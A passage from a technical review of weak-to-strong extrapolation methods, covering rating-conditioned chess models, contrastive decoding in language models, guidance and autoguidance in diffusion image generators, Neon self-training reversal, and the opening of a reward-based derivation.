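*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of line for its model Maia-3 but places the ends at 0 and 5000. It describes the upper end as engine-level, although the strongest people are rated around 3000. All the training games are between people, so none shows how a player rated 4000 should move. A request for 4000 therefore extrapolates from the data, even though the formula interpolates between 0 and 5000. Placing the upper end further out doesn't change this, because any two points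 on a line define the same line.

Maia-3's main test is how often it predicts the move a person made, which it does 57.1 percent of the time. That measure cannot be used to assess a rating of 4000, because no person plays at that level. To build a strong player, Monroe and colleagues trained a separate network on games a chess engine played against itself, replacing human games with better ones. The single network in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) also takes a rating as input and covers human play at ratings from 400 to 2800.

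The rating may also have little effect on a model's predictions. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the stated rating barely altered the quality of the moves, perhaps because the model had learned one average style for all players. The predictions for a high and a low rating are then nearly the same, and putting a large weight on their difference would mostly amplify noise.

Other models infer skill without a tag. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe did much better on a trained chess model than on a random network, so the trained model had apparently learned to estimate skill from the moves. Adding a skill vector to the model's internal values raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. Of these experiments,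 this one comes closest to moving along a reliability direction, but it compared the altered model with the original, so it doesn't show whether the altered model could beat the best players in its training data.

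## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a small language model from a large one

Language models in one family are trained on the same text in the same way, and the larger ones usually predict it better. Size therefore ranks them by skill, much as ratings rank chess players. Contrastive decoding can use a large model from the family as the expert and a small one as the amateur, without further training or any estimate of accuracy.

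Li and colleagues designed the method to fix dull and rambling text rather than wrong answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always takes the most probable token, it soon starts repeating itself. When GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed this rule, 71 percent of the four-token sequences it wrote were repeats. For the much larger GPT-3 Davinci, the figure was 40 percent. Drawing tokens at random avoids the loops, but the text tends to drift off topic.

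Repetition acts like a lure. Both models often favor the repeated token, but the large one favors it less strongly and leaves some probability for better continuations. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of text on Wikipedia topics, averaging over all tokens:

| Text | Log-probability under the large model | Contrast, large minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Written by people | −3.20 | 0.62 |
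| Drawn at random from the model | −2.93 | 0.59 |

The large model alone ranks the repetitive text first and the human text last. The contrast ranks the human text first, but by a very small margin over randomly drawn text.

### Choosing the next token

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run both models on the text so far, to get two probabilities for every possible next token.
2. Discard every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's.
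3. Score each remaining token by its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur.
4. Add the score to the total for the text so far, and keep the five continuations with the highest totals.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Pennsylvania is", and the models give these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Expert | Amateur | Score | Survives the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
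| Philadelphia | 50% | 70% | −0.34 | Yes |
| Harrisburg | 35% | 10% | +1.25 | Yes |
| Pittsburgh | 10% | 12% | −0.18 | Yes |
| Lancaster | 0.5% | 0.01% | +3.91 | No |

The subtraction moves the correct answer, Harrisburg, ahead of Philadelphia. The cutoff, 5 percent here, removes Lancaster, which would otherwise score highest. The remaining words are ranked only by the difference between the two models' scores, so Pittsburgh ranks above Philadelphia although the expert gives it one fifth the probability. O'Brien and Lewis keep the cutoff but use a finite weight, which preserves some of the expert's ranking. They found that giving the two models equal and opposite weight, as in the table, worked less well.

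When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the text's score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. The continuations no longer repeated themselves, but they had little to do with their prompts. With the cutoff, human judges found the method's text more coherent than text from ordinary random sampling 2.6 times as often as they found it less coherent.

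The choice of amateur also mattered. The smallest model in the expert's family worked best. An even simpler amateur, a trigram model that predicts each word from the previous two, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that such a crude model makes mistakes unlike the expert's, so subtracting its predictions doesn't show where the expert goes wrong. In summarization, a small amateur gave worse results than no contrast, because the most probable output of either model is already a good summary and the method penalizes outputs that the amateur also rates as probable.

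### Reasoning tests in 2023

O'Brien and Lewis applied contrastive decoding to questions with right and wrong answers. Their experts were LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and their usual amateur had 1.5 billion. Running this amateur added about 3 percent to the largest expert's computation. The table gives results for the largest expert alone and with the method at a weight of 1.5.

| Test | Expert alone | Weight 1.5 |
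|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| ASDiv (simpler word problems) | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| SVAMP (reworded word problems) | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 84.2% | 87.4% |
| StrategyQA (indirect factual questions) | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| Bare multiplication and subtraction | 58.4% | 57.6% |
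| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.2% | 69.9% |

Smaller experts lost more on CommonsenseQA, between 1.9 and 3.6 points. The TriviaQA scores are too low for both methods, because about half of a sample of answers marked wrong were right. Correcting for this raises both scores to around 85 percent but leaves the two-point gap between them.

The gains on the mathematics problems came from better reasoning rather than better arithmetic. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These differences are small for a sample of 100, but they are consistent with the slight loss on pure arithmetic. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, contrastive decoding did not consistently improve their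 answers.

Sharpening cannot explain these gains, because the large model alone already chose its most probable token at every step. The gains also don't come only from removing random slips, because the contrast still helped when the final answer was the most common one among 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The large model alone scored 68.0 percent this way, and the contrast raised the score to 74.0 percent. Applying the cutoff without the subtraction didn't improve the vote.

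The gain disappeared when the amateur was stronger. With a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur, the large model's GSM8K score fell to 49.9 percent, slightly below its score without contrast. A copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model saved a tenth of the way through training raised the score to 57.0 percent. O'Brien and Lewis also tried using the large model as its own amateur by showing it examples with wrong reasoning. This raised the score by only one point, perhaps because the misled model still got 41.3 percent right.

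These results date from 2023, and the models were not trained to follow instructions. O'Brien and Lewis say the effect on larger, tuned models has not yet been established.

### Newer amateurs and a new use

Recent work mostly builds the amateur from the expert itself. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) runs the same model again with key words in the recent text hidden. It applies the contrast only where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, which leaves predictions for easy tokens unchanged, as the cutoff also tends to do. *LoopCD* (2026) uses models that pass their input through the same layers several times, and takes the prediction from an earlier pass as the amateur. It also tests an amateur made by adding random noise to the expert's final internal values. This is a useful control for any contrast, since a noisy copy is worse than the expert but has no systematic errors to reveal.

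The difference between two good predictions may be small. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) tries to speed up contrastive decoding by having a light model propose several tokens for the large one to check. Training the light model to imitate the contrast did not reliably help, because the contrast was often smaller than the light model's own error. Similarly, if expert and novice labelers mostly agree, the difference between a model's predictions of their labels could be smaller than the model's error.

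*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses the contrast to generate training text. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on about 100 million words. They used one of the best models as the expert and a copy of it saved after 500 training steps as the amateur. They generated about 100 million tokens with this pair, then trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70 percent original and 30 percent generated text.

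The table compares ways of generating the extra text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow changes to objects through a story.

| Generated text | Average gain on seven tests | Entity tracking | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8% | 24.46 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 3.0% | 28.1% | 23.56 |
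| Random sampling with the cutoff | 0.7% | 25.5% | 24.33 |
| Contrast with the cutoff | 4.9% | 30.4% | 23.73 |

Text written with the contrast helped most on tests of reasoning or world knowledge. Ordinary sampling did slightly better on perplexity and on the main grammar test. The cutoff alone was the least useful, so the improvement comes from the subtraction. However, the early copy was the best of about a dozen amateurs that the researchers compared on these same tests, so part of its lead over ordinary sampling may be luck. Among the other amateurs, the best smaller model gave an average gain of 3.6 percent, and the best one made by randomly switching off connections gave 3.3 percent.

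Other projects train existing models on contrasts. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model before and after it is trained to follow instructions, and *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the contrast during training, partly to avoid running two models for every token. Researchers also use contrastive decoding to reduce how often models invent details when describing images, although *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) questions whether it works for this purpose.

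### Contrasting two prompts

The two predictions can also come from one model given two different prompts. In Sanchez and colleagues' experiments, amplifying the difference between these predictions strengthened the prompt's influence on the text.

On 164 programming tasks, a small model's chance of solving a task on the first attempt rose from 11.0 percent to 11.8 at a weight of 1.1, then fell to 8.6 at a weight of 2. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded fell at every weight above 1, from 22.0 percent to 17.6 at a weight of 2. The guided model's attempts varied less, so it missed some rare correct solutions. Accuracy on mathematics problems also improved at low weights and dropped above about 1.5.

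Much higher weights worked best for following style instructions. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a chatbot's standard instruction with an altered one, such as a request to write a sad response. At a weight of 3, human judges preferred the guided reply 75 percent of the time when judging how well it followed the altered instruction, and they saw no loss of relevance to the user's question. Contrasting two prompts moves the text toward whatever distinguishes the favored prompt from the other. This makes answers more accurate only if the model's mistakes come from underusing the prompt.

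### The size of the hypothetical model

Chang and colleagues prove that contrastive decoding reproduces the predictions of a larger model if each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Each token can have its own intercept and its own slope, positive or negative.

The proof takes the line for one token and marks two points on it, the amateur's logit and the expert's. Extending the contrast to a weight of w moves along the line to

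log size_w = log size_amateur + w (log size_expert − log size_amateur)

The same weight reaches the same size for every token, so all the extrapolated logits belong to one hypothetical model. Removing the logarithms gives its size:

size_w = size_expert × (size_expert / size_amateur)^(w − 1)

Chang and colleagues set the strength through the amateur's temperature T, which corresponds to a weight of T/(T − 1). Their main experiments used two models from the Pythia family, with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters. The expert is about 99 times as large as the amateur, so the formula gives these sizes:

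| Temperature T | Weight w | Size of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 11.5 billion |
| 4 | 1.33 | 32 billion |
| 3 | 1.5 | 69 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 680 billion |
| 1.33 | 4 | 6.6 quadrillion |

In tests, contrastive decoding falls far short of matching models of these sizes. In theory, a weight of 1.12 is enough to match a 12-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with the real Pythia model of that size on six question-answering and word-prediction tests, choosing the best temperature for each test. Contrastive decoding had lower perplexity on only two.

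O'Brien and Lewis's mathematics results depart from the theory in another way. With a 65-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, weights of 1.25, 1.5 and 2 correspond to models with about 170 billion, 430 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Accuracy should therefore have kept rising, but it peaked at a weight of 1.25 and was below the expert's at a weight of 2. With the 7-billion-parameter amateur, a weight of 1.5 corresponds to about 200 billion parameters, so this amateur should also have helped, but it lowered the score.

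Linear extrapolation is therefore fairly accurate over a short distance at best. Chang and colleagues suggest that it fails more badly on some tasks than on others, which would explain why the best temperature varies by task.

### Obvious blindness

Linear extrapolation fails most clearly for obvious answers. In Chang and colleagues' question about bees, suppose the small model gives "Bees" a probability of 30 percent and "Invertebrates" 0.1 percent, while the large model gives them 45 and 5 percent. An even larger model would presumably still prefer "Bees".

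Yet the ratio between the two answers has fallen from 300 to 9, and the contrast continues that fall. At a weight of 2, the ratio becomes 9²/300, or 0.27, so "Invertebrates" is almost four times as probable as "Bees". By the flip condition, "Invertebrates" overtakes "Bees" at a weight of 1.63. The cutoff doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because its 5 percent is just over a tenth of the 45 percent for "Bees". A stricter cutoff would, but it would also remove many good alternatives and make the text less varied.

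The same effect appears in ordinary phrases. Chang and colleagues traced the probabilities for "President of the United States Joe Biden", which even small models complete easily. At a temperature of 1, where the method uses only the ratio of the two models' probabilities, it gave every correct next word a probability close to zero. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities were still far from those of the real models.

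Extending the line also gives misleading results when the two models were trained on different text, because it reverses the amateur's bias. Suppose that in some context the amateur gives Biden four times the probability of Trump, and the expert gives them equal probability. A weight of 2 then makes Trump four times as likely as Biden, although neither model rated Trump as more likely. Other researchers use this reversal to imitate a model trained on less toxic text, by subtracting the predictions of a model trained on toxic text.

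### Fitting a curve through intermediate sizes

Extrapolating probabilities instead of logits would avoid the mistake about bees. Another step of the same size would raise "Bees" from 45 to 60 percent and "Invertebrates" only from 5 to 10. But probabilities cannot rise forever, which is why the curves that Chang and colleagues fit flatten out. Their method, asymptotic probability decoding, assumes that a token's falling probability follows

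p(s) = p_∞ + a e^(−b(s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and the positive numbers a, b and d set the height, steepness and starting point of the fall. p_∞ is the estimated probability for an infinitely large model. When a probability rises with size, the method fits the curve to 1 minus that probability.

Models of intermediate size improve the fit, but even with only the smallest and largest Pythia models, the method produced more factual text than ordinary contrastive decoding. In the full version, Chang and colleagues ran the whole family on a million lines of Wikipedia, about 1.6 percent of its text. At each position, they recorded the probabilities of the expert's 20 most likely tokens and some random others. They then trained a copy of the amateur so that the usual subtraction gave probabilities that could serve as end points of the curves. No curve of the right shape could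 pass through both a wrong end point and the recorded probabilities, and the training penalized the mismatch. A further penalty kept the copy close to the original amateur. Without it, the copy's logits shrank to zero, so subtracting them left the expert's predictions unchanged.

The intermediate models are no longer needed once the amateur has been adjusted, so generating text takes no more compute than with ordinary contrastive decoding. The table gives the Pythia models' perplexities (lower is better).

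| Test | 6.9B alone | 6.9B with contrastive decoding | 6.9B with the fitted curves | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC (science), relevant facts given | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| ARC (school science) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
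| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The fitted curves outperform the 12-billion-parameter model in three of the six rows. The two QASC rows support the account of obvious blindness, because the curves have a clear advantage over the straight line only when the relevant facts are supplied and the answer is easier to see.

Accuracy improved less than perplexity. On CommonsenseQA, the 6.9-billion-parameter model answered 65.8 percent of questions correctly on its own, 67.1 percent with contrastive decoding and 68.5 percent with the curves, compared with 66.0 percent for the larger model. Chang and colleagues left out every question whose right answer was not among the model's 20 most probable tokens, so the tests don't show whether extrapolation can recover an answer to which the expert assigns a very low probability.

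Results were mixed in other model families. With Qwen1.5 models of 4 and 0.5 billion parameters, contrastive decoding raised the perplexity in all six rows, perhaps because the two sizes were too close, while the curves lowered it in four. In the OPT family, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one in five rows. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because the two were trained differently. Continuing the trend in size may not improve the answers when larger models are not reliably better.

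To test factual accuracy in longer text, Chang and colleagues had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia. They counted how many of the names mentioned did not appear on the relevant pages, and how many of the sentences those pages supported. With the same sampling settings and similar variety of wording, the results were:

| Expert and method | Names not on the pages | Supported sentences | Severely repetitive texts |
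|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, contrastive decoding | 40.9% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, fitted curves | 40.0% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| OPT, contrastive decoding | 36.0% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| OPT, fitted curves | 32.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |

Using the curves made the text somewhat more factual, especially for OPT, but roughly doubled the share of severely repetitive texts. Online workers who checked continuations of 150 prompts also rated text generated with the curves as more factual. But their factuality ratings were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.39 between two workers.

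The curves helped only after training on many examples. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each token during generation, perplexity stayed close to that of the expert alone, and on LAMBADA it was slightly worse. The probabilities from a few model sizes are probably too noisy to determine a curve, whereas training the amateur averages over many positions. The smallest models were also needed, because the text became less factual without them. A hospital with labelers at several skill levels would likewise do better to learn how answers change with skill across many questions than to fit a new curve to each question. It would also need to keep its weakest labelers in the data.

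## Guidance in image generators: which weak model helps

In contrastive decoding, the best amateur was usually a smaller or earlier version of the expert, but experiments with language models rarely isolate the reason. Image generators allow a cleaner test because researchers can damage a generator in a known way, use a more heavily damaged copy as the weak model, and see whether contrasting the two repairs the damage.

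Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. To make a new image, the generator starts with pure noise and removes it over several dozen to about a thousand steps, running the network at each step.

The predicted clean image minus the noisy one also indicates which small changes would make the noisy image more probable. Divided by the variance of the noise, this difference approximates the gradient of the noisy image's log-probability. Extrapolating from one predicted image through another therefore extrapolates from one such gradient through another. A guided generator does this at every step, and the weight w again sets how far it extrapolates.

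### Classifier-free guidance

In classifier-free guidance, one network makes predictions both with and without the class label. Ho and Salimans trained theirs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes such as dog breeds, and left out the label in 10, 20 or 50 percent of the training examples. Leaving it out in 10 or 20 percent worked about equally well, and 50 percent did worse, so the weak prediction, made without the label, needs only a small part of the training.

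The usual measure of success is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns each generated and real image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spread of the two sets, with lower scores being better. FID measures closeness to the training images, not whether a judgment is correct. On a similar measure for medical answers, a model that copied all its doctors' mistakes, as often as they made them, would get a perfect score.

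Ho and Salimans also report the Inception score, which is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images together cover many classes. The table gives their results for images 128 pixels wide, with weights converted so that 1 means no guidance.

| Weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
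| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

At a weight of 2, FID is already worse than without guidance, but the Inception score keeps rising. Strongly guided images are easy to recognize, but they resemble each other and have saturated colors. Choosing the weight by the Inception score alone would have led to a weight far above the one with the best FID.

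The earlier method, classifier guidance, used a separately trained classifier to steer each image toward the intended class. The two scores also depend on classifiers, so the method might have scored well by fooling them. Ho and Salimans designed classifier-free guidance partly to settle this doubt. It uses no classifier during generation, yet it produces the same trade-off between the two scores.

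### Why variety falls faster than the formula implies

Applied to whole images, the formula for combining two predictions gives a distribution that favors images more typical of the requested class than of images in general, which already reduces variety. But Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guided generators don't sample from this distribution. To do so, a generator would need to combine the two clean distributions and then blur the result with noise. Instead, at each step, guidance combines two distributions that noise has already blurred, which gives a different result.

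Bradley and Nakkiran calculate the effect for the case where each image is a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve with variance 2 overall and 1 within the requested class. The table applies their results to four weights. Of the two types of sampler, one adds a little fresh noise at each step and the other is deterministic.

| Weight | Variance by the formula | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
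|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

At a guidance weight of 5, the deterministic sampler's variance is less than a fifth of what the formula implies. In another example with two well-separated clusters, the formula leaves the requested cluster almost unchanged, but guidance shifts that cluster's average.

*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives the exact distribution for the deterministic sampler, which equals the formula's distribution multiplied by a penalty on each image. The penalty depends on the squared disagreement between the two gradients, summed along the path from noise to the image and multiplied by w(w − 1)/2. Raising the weight w from 1.5 to 3 makes this multiplier eight times as large. In the bell-curve example, the gradients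 disagree more the further a number lies from the center, so the penalty mostly removes unusual values.

A model that chooses from a short list of diagnoses avoids this problem, because a program can calculate the formula for every answer and rescale the results. The problem remains for long text, where rescaling at every token, as contrastive decoding does, gives a different result from weighting whole texts.

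Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two ways guidance could make images look better. It could move them away from the real images in a pleasing direction, for example from cluttered web photographs toward a single clear subject, or it could correct the network's errors in imitating the real images. Surpassing the best labeler would be the first kind of improvement, since it means departing from the data, but only the second kind can improve FID.

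### A smaller, less trained guide

Karras and colleagues argue that much of the benefit of classifier-free guidance comes from a difference in quality between the predictions made with and without class labels. One of their generators had an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. Training heavily penalizes a network for giving a real image too little probability, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, and a worse network spreads it more widely still. The ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's is therefore highest near the real images and falls with distance. Moving samples in the direction that increases this ratio pulls stray ones back toward the data.

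If the benefit comes from the difference in quality, the weak model can also receive the label. Karras and colleagues therefore developed autoguidance, where the weak model has the same task, labels and training data as the strong one but is smaller and less trained. For a generator of 512-pixel ImageNet images, they used a weak model that was one size smaller and had processed a sixteenth as many images during training.

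| Method | Best weight | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 2.56 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 1.40 | 2.23 |
| Classifier-free guidance at some noise levels only | 2.10 | 1.68 |
| Autoguidance, smaller and less trained guide | 2.10 | 1.34 |
| Autoguidance, less trained guide of the same size | 2.20 | 1.51 |
| Autoguidance, smaller guide with full training | 1.80 | 2.13 |

Most of the improvement came from shortening the guide's training. Training the guide added only 3.6 percent to the training compute. Autoguidance also works without labels, unlike classifier-free guidance, which needs a label to leave out. It improved the FID of a generator without labels from 11.67 to 3.86, and that of the largest generator with labels from 1.91 to 1.25.

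Autoguidance also preserved more variety. As the weight rose, classifier-free guidance turned an unusual picture of a palace into an idealized one, while autoguidance produced a wider range of compositions. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) applied autoguidance to the shapes of molecules and found higher precision (the share of generated items that resemble real ones) but possibly less variety, as measured by recall (the share of real items that the generator can reproduce).

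Large weights also cause trouble with this kind of guide. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), colors became oversaturated at weights above about 2. The researchers split the difference between the two predictions into a part parallel to the strong prediction and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part, which can only lengthen or shorten the strong prediction, made up 50 to 60 percent of the difference's size. A version that handles the two parts separately tolerated weights of 2.5 to 3.

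Karras and colleagues found several other weak models less useful as guides. Training the guide on fewer images brought no apparent benefit. When the main model stored its numbers at reduced precision, a copy with even lower precision was not a useful guide. A guide two sizes smaller helped, but the results became very sensitive to the guidance weight. Two separately trained networks also differ by chance, for example in their random starting values, so the gap in quality must be large enough to outweigh these differences.

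The contrast includes every difference between the two models, and accuracy may be only one of them. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tries to narrow the difference by removing just one learned summary of the image from the weak prediction. *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection* (2025) instead allows almost any two models as the weak and strong pair. One of its pairs is an ordinary generator and a model tuned to human preferences. The paper evaluates this pair with scores that predict what people like. Contrasting these two models amplifies whatever the tuning changed, whether or not that makes the images more accurate.

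### Matched and mismatched damage

Karras and colleagues tested whether the weak model must have the same faults as the strong one by damaging copies of the generator whose FID was 2.56. They used a lightly damaged copy as the strong model and a more heavily damaged copy as the weak model.

In one version, they damaged the network with dropout, which switches off a random share of its units. In another, they added noise to its input images, raising the noise level by a fixed percentage.

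| Damage (strong, weak) | FID of strong model | FID of weak model | Best weight | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (5%, 10%) | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Added noise (10%, 20%) | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.00 | 2.56 |

In both cases, two damaged models together matched the undamaged one, although neither came close alone. The undamaged model corresponds to the extrapolated labeler, which is better than either of the labelers being contrasted. The best weights, 2.25 and 2.00, also fit the earlier derivation for errors that shrink as skill increases, which gives an ideal weight of 2 if doubling the damage doubles the error.

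Guidance failed when the two models were damaged in different ways. With dropout in the strong model and added noise in the weak one, or the reverse, every weight above 1 gave images that were worse than the strong model's own, or no better. The weak model was still much worse than the strong one, so a large gap in quality was not enough for guidance to work. By the same reasoning, the hospital should not choose its novices by low accuracy alone. Students who misread questions because they are rushing would not help correct a specialist who overdiagnoses hormone disorders.

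The successful repairs brought FID back to the undamaged generator's level but no lower. Both copies had the same remaining faults, so guidance didn't correct them. Reducing those faults required a guide in which they were more severe, and the smaller, less trained guide lowered FID to 1.34.

This is strong evidence that the two sources must share their errors, but the conditions were favorable. Karras and colleagues had created the damage, knew that both copies had the same kind, and had the undamaged generator for comparison. Nobody has an equivalent of the undamaged generator for a panel of doctors who all make the same mistake.

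Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, tried to avoid training a separate guide. Their weak model was the generator itself with dropout switched on, which they expected to worsen its existing faults. Guiding with this model gave an FID of 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance. FD-DINOv2, a similar distance based on a different recognition network, worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Karras and colleagues' trained guide had improved it to 36.67.

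Gu and Hou present this as a strong baseline for guidance without an extra model, but its results are no better than those without guidance. Dropout had worked as a guide only when the strong model was also degraded by dropout. Here it added faults that the strong model didn't have.

### Moving away from a self-trained copy

A generator that trains on its own images gets worse, which offers another way to make a weak model. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, use it in three steps:

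1. Generate a set of images with the original model.
2. Briefly train a copy of the model on them.
3. Move the original model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, away from those of the copy.

The third step extrapolates the parameters instead of the predictions:

new parameters = original + g (original − copy)

If the copy is the novice and the original is the expert, a strength of g corresponds to a weight of 1 + g. As with moving a labeler's embedding, the result equals an extrapolation of the outputs only where the network responds linearly. But the user ends up with one ordinary model that runs at the usual speed.

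Neon improved the FID of one ImageNet generator from 1.28 to 1.02, using 750,000 generated images and adding 0.36 percent to the original training computation. With only 1,000 generated images, FID still reached 1.05. Another generator's FID on photographs of faces fell from 2.39 to 1.12.

The method depends on a condition that Alemohammad and colleagues call anti-alignment. A small change to the parameters that makes the model fit its own images better must make it fit real images worse. Moving the opposite way then improves the fit to real images. For a short distance k, the change in the error on real images is approximately

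k s + ½ k² z

Here s measures how well the two effects line up, and is negative under anti-alignment, while z measures how sharply the error curves upward. If z is positive, the best distance is −s/z, and going more than twice that far makes the error larger than it was at the start. The experiments showed the same pattern, with FID improving up to a certain strength and then worsening.

Alemohammad and colleagues prove that anti-alignment holds near a good model when the sampling method favors images to which the model already gives high probability. Low temperatures, cutoffs and classifier-free guidance all do this. The generated images then include too many typical ones, and training on them makes the model give unusual images even less probability. Reversing the change caused by this training gives unusual images more probability.

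Neon makes images more varied because it moves away from a copy that concentrates its probability too much, whereas classifier-free guidance makes them more alike because it moves away from a model that spreads its probability too widely. In tests of Neon on small photographs, precision fell steadily as the strength increased, while recall rose to a peak near the best FID and then declined. The improvement in FID therefore came with more images that don't resemble real ones.

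According to the theory, Neon would also do harm if the sampling method favored unlikely images, as a temperature above 1 does. Training on the generated images should then improve a good model, so moving away from the copy trained on them would make the model worse. Whether this step helps therefore depends on how the weak model was made, not just on its lower quality.

The weak model's faults must again resemble the strong model's. Alemohammad and colleagues took a generator with an FID of 1.97, trained copies of it on images from several sources, and used each copy as the weak model. Training on the generator's own images lowered the FID to 1.38. Training on images from two generators of other types lowered it to 1.59 and 1.80, so their faults partly overlapped with those of the original generator. Training on real photographs with artificial damage brought no improvement.

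The proof assumes a model that is already good, but Neon also worked on weaker models. A generator trained on 30,000 real images and then improved with Neon nearly matched one trained on 50,000.

### Making the weak model's faults clearer

If the weak model's purpose is to reveal faults, exaggerating those faults might help. *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs* (Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) tested this idea on generators that turn a list of random numbers into an image in a single step. Small changes to the list affect the image much more in some directions than in others. As a generator trains on its own images, it comes to respond mainly to changes in a few directions, and distortions appear in the directions with the strongest effect.

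Batsell and colleagues therefore altered the generated images before training the weak copy on them. They moved part of the response from the weaker directions to the strongest, which exaggerated the distortions. Otherwise, they followed the same procedure as Neon. All five generators made 256-pixel ImageNet images, and the table gives their FIDs.

| Generator | Original | Neon | Neon with altered images |
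|---|---|---|---|
| IMM | 8.34 | 7.32 | 6.25 |
| MeanFlow, base size | 6.08 | 5.70 | 5.60 |
| MeanFlow, large | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.70 |
| AlphaFlow, base size | 5.55 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| AlphaFlow, extra large | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

The change roughly doubled Neon's improvement for IMM and the smaller AlphaFlow model. For the large MeanFlow model, it added only 0.04, about twice the variation between repeated runs.

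The altered images also helped when Batsell and colleagues extrapolated predictions instead of parameters. They followed SIMS, a 2024 method that keeps the self-trained copy running and moves away from its prediction at each step. IMM's FID fell from 8.34 to 7.59 with ordinary generated images and to 6.92 with altered ones.

The effect on variety depends on the measure. Compared with plain Neon, the altered images lowered IMM's recall by 0.007 but raised its coverage, a similar measure less sensitive to outliers, by 0.021.

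Exaggerating the distortions gave IMM its best FID when Batsell and colleagues transferred about a fifth of the energy in the weaker directions. Transferring more made the FID slightly worse. To test whether any damage to the images would be enough, they also added random noise of the same magnitude to the smaller MeanFlow model's images. The noisy images were less useful as a weak model than those with exaggerated distortions.

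## Treating the contrast as a reward

FID measures how close generated images are to real ones, so it cannot show that a generator has surpassed the images it learned from. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test. It trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward, a number that scores the results of the model's actions. The model chooses its actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. A labeler's predicted answers also form a policy, with answers as the actions.

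The contrast between the expert and novice policies can serve as a reward. Extrapolation is then the best way to earn that reward without moving too far from the novice.

### The reward implied by two policies

Designers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, such as its own starting point. The new policy p maximizes

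average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p − log p_ref over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

p* = p_ref × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is the reward for each answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p* / p_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

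β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Z doesn't depend on p and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is p*.

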